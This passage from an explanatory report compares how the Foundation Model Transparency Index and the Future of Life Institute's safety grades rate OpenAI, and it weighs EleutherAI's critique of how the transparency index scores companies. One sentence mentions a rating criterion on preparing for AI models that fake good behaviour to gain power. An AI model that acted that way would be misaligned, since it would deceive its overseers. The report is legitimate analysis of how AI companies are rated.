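"The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index" also acknowledges that such pressures cannot explain everything, because IBM earned all 34 upstream points. However, IBM may have had less to lose. It reported that its model cost about $10 million, and Writer, the only other company to disclose a cost, gave $7–8 million. Their openness shows that a company can publish this information, but it is little evidence of how much a company competing to build the most capable models would lose by doing so.

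Competition is a plausible reason for OpenAI to keep o3's architecture and compute secret, but a weaker one for some of the other questions it left blank. In the GPT-5.2 summary, OpenAI confirmed that it trains on data from ChatGPT, uses outside vendors to create data, and generates more with its own earlier models. A year earlier, it had left the questions on all three blank for o3. It disclosed this information once the law required a summary, so it probably withheld it for o3 more because it had no obligation to share it than because it needed to keep it secret.

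## How trackers cite the scores and what other ratings show

The index is one of several public ratings of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades companies' safety practices twice a year, ranked OpenAI second of nine in July 2026, seven months after OpenAI ranked seventh of 13 in the index. The ranks differ mostly because the two ratings cover different companies and use different criteria.

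### Who cites the scores

AI Lab Watch is a one-person website on which Zach Stein-Perlman graded AI companies on their preparations for extreme risks. He did not use the index in those grades. He listed other people's scorecards in a separate Resources section, which he described in an AI Lab Watch post as "not connected to the scorecard".

The site's own criteria include tests for dangerous capabilities, published safety research, and protection of model weights from theft. Stein-Perlman called the scores and the weights given to the criteria "largely judgment calls". The scoring was also strict, with no company getting above 5% on protecting its model weights or above 8% on preparing for models that fake good behaviour to gain power.

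Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, three months before the third edition of the index came out, so the site never included OpenAI's score of 35.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but also out of date on this point. It lists the transparency index as related work but mentions only the 2023 and 2024 editions. The Institute builds some other groups' work into its evidence, including Stein-Perlman's list of safety research, which Institute staff extended after the site stopped being updated. It also uses two safety benchmarks from CRFM but does not list the transparency scores among the work it incorporates.

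Journalists have used the scores more loosely. Fortune (2023) summed up the first edition as "everyone failed", although the index sets no pass mark. That summary also leaves out the differences between companies, such as OpenAI scoring well above the average and 6 points behind the leader, Meta.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Institute's 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which OpenAI and four others answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domains.

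| Domain | Indicators | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | C | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | C+ | B- | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | C | B | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B- | B+ | B- |
| Overall | 37 | C | C+ | C |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in the same month as the Transparency Index's third edition, had also put OpenAI among the top three, with a C+. OpenAI's better result on safety therefore isn't simply due to improvement since December 2025. The drop to a C could reflect a very small change, since OpenAI's numerical score was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

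The Institute publishes the evidence and some of the experts' comments, but keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can't trace a C+ to particular facts the way they can trace each of the index's 100 points. But the experts can give partial credit and weigh a serious failing more heavily than a minor one.

Information sharing is OpenAI's best domain. Its name suggests that it is the closest to the transparency index, but none of its ten indicators concerns training data or compute. Two cover technical documents: the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and the specification of how the model should behave. Anthropic publishes both, while OpenAI publishes only the specification.

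Five more indicators record voluntary cooperation, such as signing the EU's code of practice, reporting to a G7 process on AI, and answering the Institute's own survey. One of the five covers a policy position rather than a disclosure. It records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

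The remaining three cover incident reports, how openly a company's leaders discuss extreme risks, and its lobbying on AI safety laws. On lobbying, the experts criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, for backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. A B- for information sharing therefore reflects both openness and judgements about OpenAI's politics, and does not measure whether OpenAI discloses how it builds its models.

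### Why OpenAI ranks higher on safety

OpenAI ranks second of nine in the Institute's safety rating and seventh of 13 in the 2025 transparency index, partly because the two ratings cover different companies. The Institute concentrates on companies with the most capable models, and picked them partly from a public leaderboard. It did not grade IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs or Amazon, which all scored above OpenAI in the transparency index. Among the eight companies in both ratings, Anthropic is first on both safety and transparency. OpenAI is second on safety and third on transparency, while Google is third on safety and second on transparency.

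The other main cause is the index's upstream group, in which OpenAI earned 1 of 34 points for o3. Without that group, OpenAI would score slightly above average, with about 52% of the model and downstream points compared with about 48% for all 13 companies. Those two groups include the risk evaluations, safeguards and policies that also earn credit in safety ratings.

The Institute praises OpenAI most on these subjects. It ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment, and two of its experts considered OpenAI's coverage of risks the broadest of any company. A company's secrecy about data and compute has little effect on its safety grade.

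The index and the Future of Life Institute's rating can differ on the same subject because the index covers what a company discloses, while the Institute's rating covers what it does. The Institute counts external testing among OpenAI's strengths, but OpenAI received only one of the index's three points on the subject because of gaps in what it disclosed. A company can arrange a lot of testing and still reveal little about the contracts. The Institute's report also notes that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limit the independence of their testers, which is a reason to want the terms made public.

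The difference can also work against OpenAI. It earned all three of the index's points on accountability, which includes whistleblower protection, but only a C from the Institute on governance. OpenAI was one of only two companies in the Institute's edition that had published a whistleblowing policy. The experts gave it credit for that but found that its record did not match the policy.

OpenAI was also the only company to tell the Institute how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It acknowledged that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI would earn credit for this answer in a rating of disclosure, but the Institute used it as evidence of a weakness and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread.

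### Does the index reward the right things?

In October 2023, Lambert and colleagues published a critique with EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, and argued that the index was too generous to OpenAI. In their view, an index designed for researchers would have given GPT-4 a 0, and one designed for regulators would have scored it far below 48.

EleutherAI's criticism starts with the equal weighting of the indicators. It calculated that releasing a model's weights and training data, which it regards as the most basic form of transparency, was directly worth 3 points out of 100. Other subjects counted several times. For example, there were separate indicators for whether a developer described its model's limitations, demonstrated them, and had a third party evaluate them. A developer that concentrated on releasing its data, model and evaluation methods could score as low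 as 30.

The index's makers replied that open weights help a developer earn six points, including those for a change log and for letting outsiders query the model. But OpenAI had earned five of the six with GPT-4, whose weights are private. It therefore lost only one point by withholding the weights, which supports the critics on this question.

The 2025 edition still counts every question equally. It merges some overlapping questions and includes more on training data, but a company still earns only one point directly for releasing its model weights. Counting weights and data more heavily would lower OpenAI's score, since it releases neither for o3.

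A second complaint was that the index gave credit for paperwork. GPT-4 received half the points on "Methods" and "Model Basics", although EleutherAI found no significant detail in OpenAI's account of how it made the model. The critics also objected to points for writing about possible harms. They compared this to a gun company handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries, which may be good practice but does not make the company more transparent.

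The comparison is fair for general warnings but less so for test results. When OpenAI publishes o3's results on tests of biological or cyber risk, outsiders learn something about that model that they might not be able to find out themselves. The 2025 index gives points for such results as well as for descriptions.

Bommasani and colleagues addressed much of the rest of this complaint in the rewrite by making several indicators stricter. OpenAI scored zero for o3 on basic model information and on training methods, which is close to what the critics thought GPT-4 deserved. Some of the drop in OpenAI's score therefore came from a correction that critics had asked for.

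EleutherAI also called the index "pay-to-win", predicting that large companies would hire staff to write documents for it while small developers fell behind. Companies that work with the index team gain points, but the 2025 results don't support the prediction about size. Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than OpenAI, Google or Meta, placed in the top three. OpenAI left half the questions blank, though it could easily afford such staff.

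### Open models

The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, a model from BigScience, an international collaboration that set out to show how to develop AI in the open. It scored 53 in the first edition, according to Fortune, with no points for risks or mitigations. EleutherAI rescored it at 85. That score isn't independent, because the critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. But they gave specific reasons for the difference.

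The index team scored some points wrongly. It marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although that information was in the BLOOM-Z paper. Other points depended on how the team interpreted the questions. EleutherAI counted at least seven points that BLOOM-Z lost because the team did not accept the model's licence as a statement of permitted uses and users, though companies could earn such points with their terms of service.

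EleutherAI also identified more than ten questions that make no sense for a model that anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model usually can't know how many people use it or in which industries without monitoring them. BLOOM-Z also missed seven points on user data. The index's makers replied that they would award these points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell such data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for not denying something obviously untrue.

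The change of method in 2024 dealt with much of this. Bommasani and colleagues asked developers to write their own reports, which let them point to the right paper or state that they held no user data. The developers of StarCoder, an open model for writing code, came first that year. This weakens the criticism that the original 100 questions themselves excluded open projects, since an open project that took part could do very well on them.

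EleutherAI had also objected that developers who rent their computers may never learn how much energy they used. The 2025 index met this objection with its rules on information held by another party.

The index is still a better fit for companies that sell a service than for research projects, because many of its questions are about products and company organisation. Stanford HAI reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release model weights, finished in the bottom half. Their rankings are weak evidence of bias against open models, because neither company wrote its own report, and a developer can release weights without disclosing anything about its data or workers.

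### Errors and the single total

EleutherAI also asked the team to show how uncertain the scores were, either with error bars or by giving less credit where scorers disagreed, and to report how much companies' objections had changed the results. Wan and colleagues now publish the rate of agreement between scorers and the average gain after companies respond, but not a margin of error for each company's score. For OpenAI, the missing margin matters most in close comparisons, such as those with Amazon and Meta in 2025, and much less for its 14-point fall.

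Finally, the critics objected to having a total score at all, because a single number hides detail and gives companies a target to optimise. The index's makers regard the simplicity of a single number as an advantage and have kept the total in every edition. The objection is reasonable in OpenAI's case, because its results vary widely by subject.
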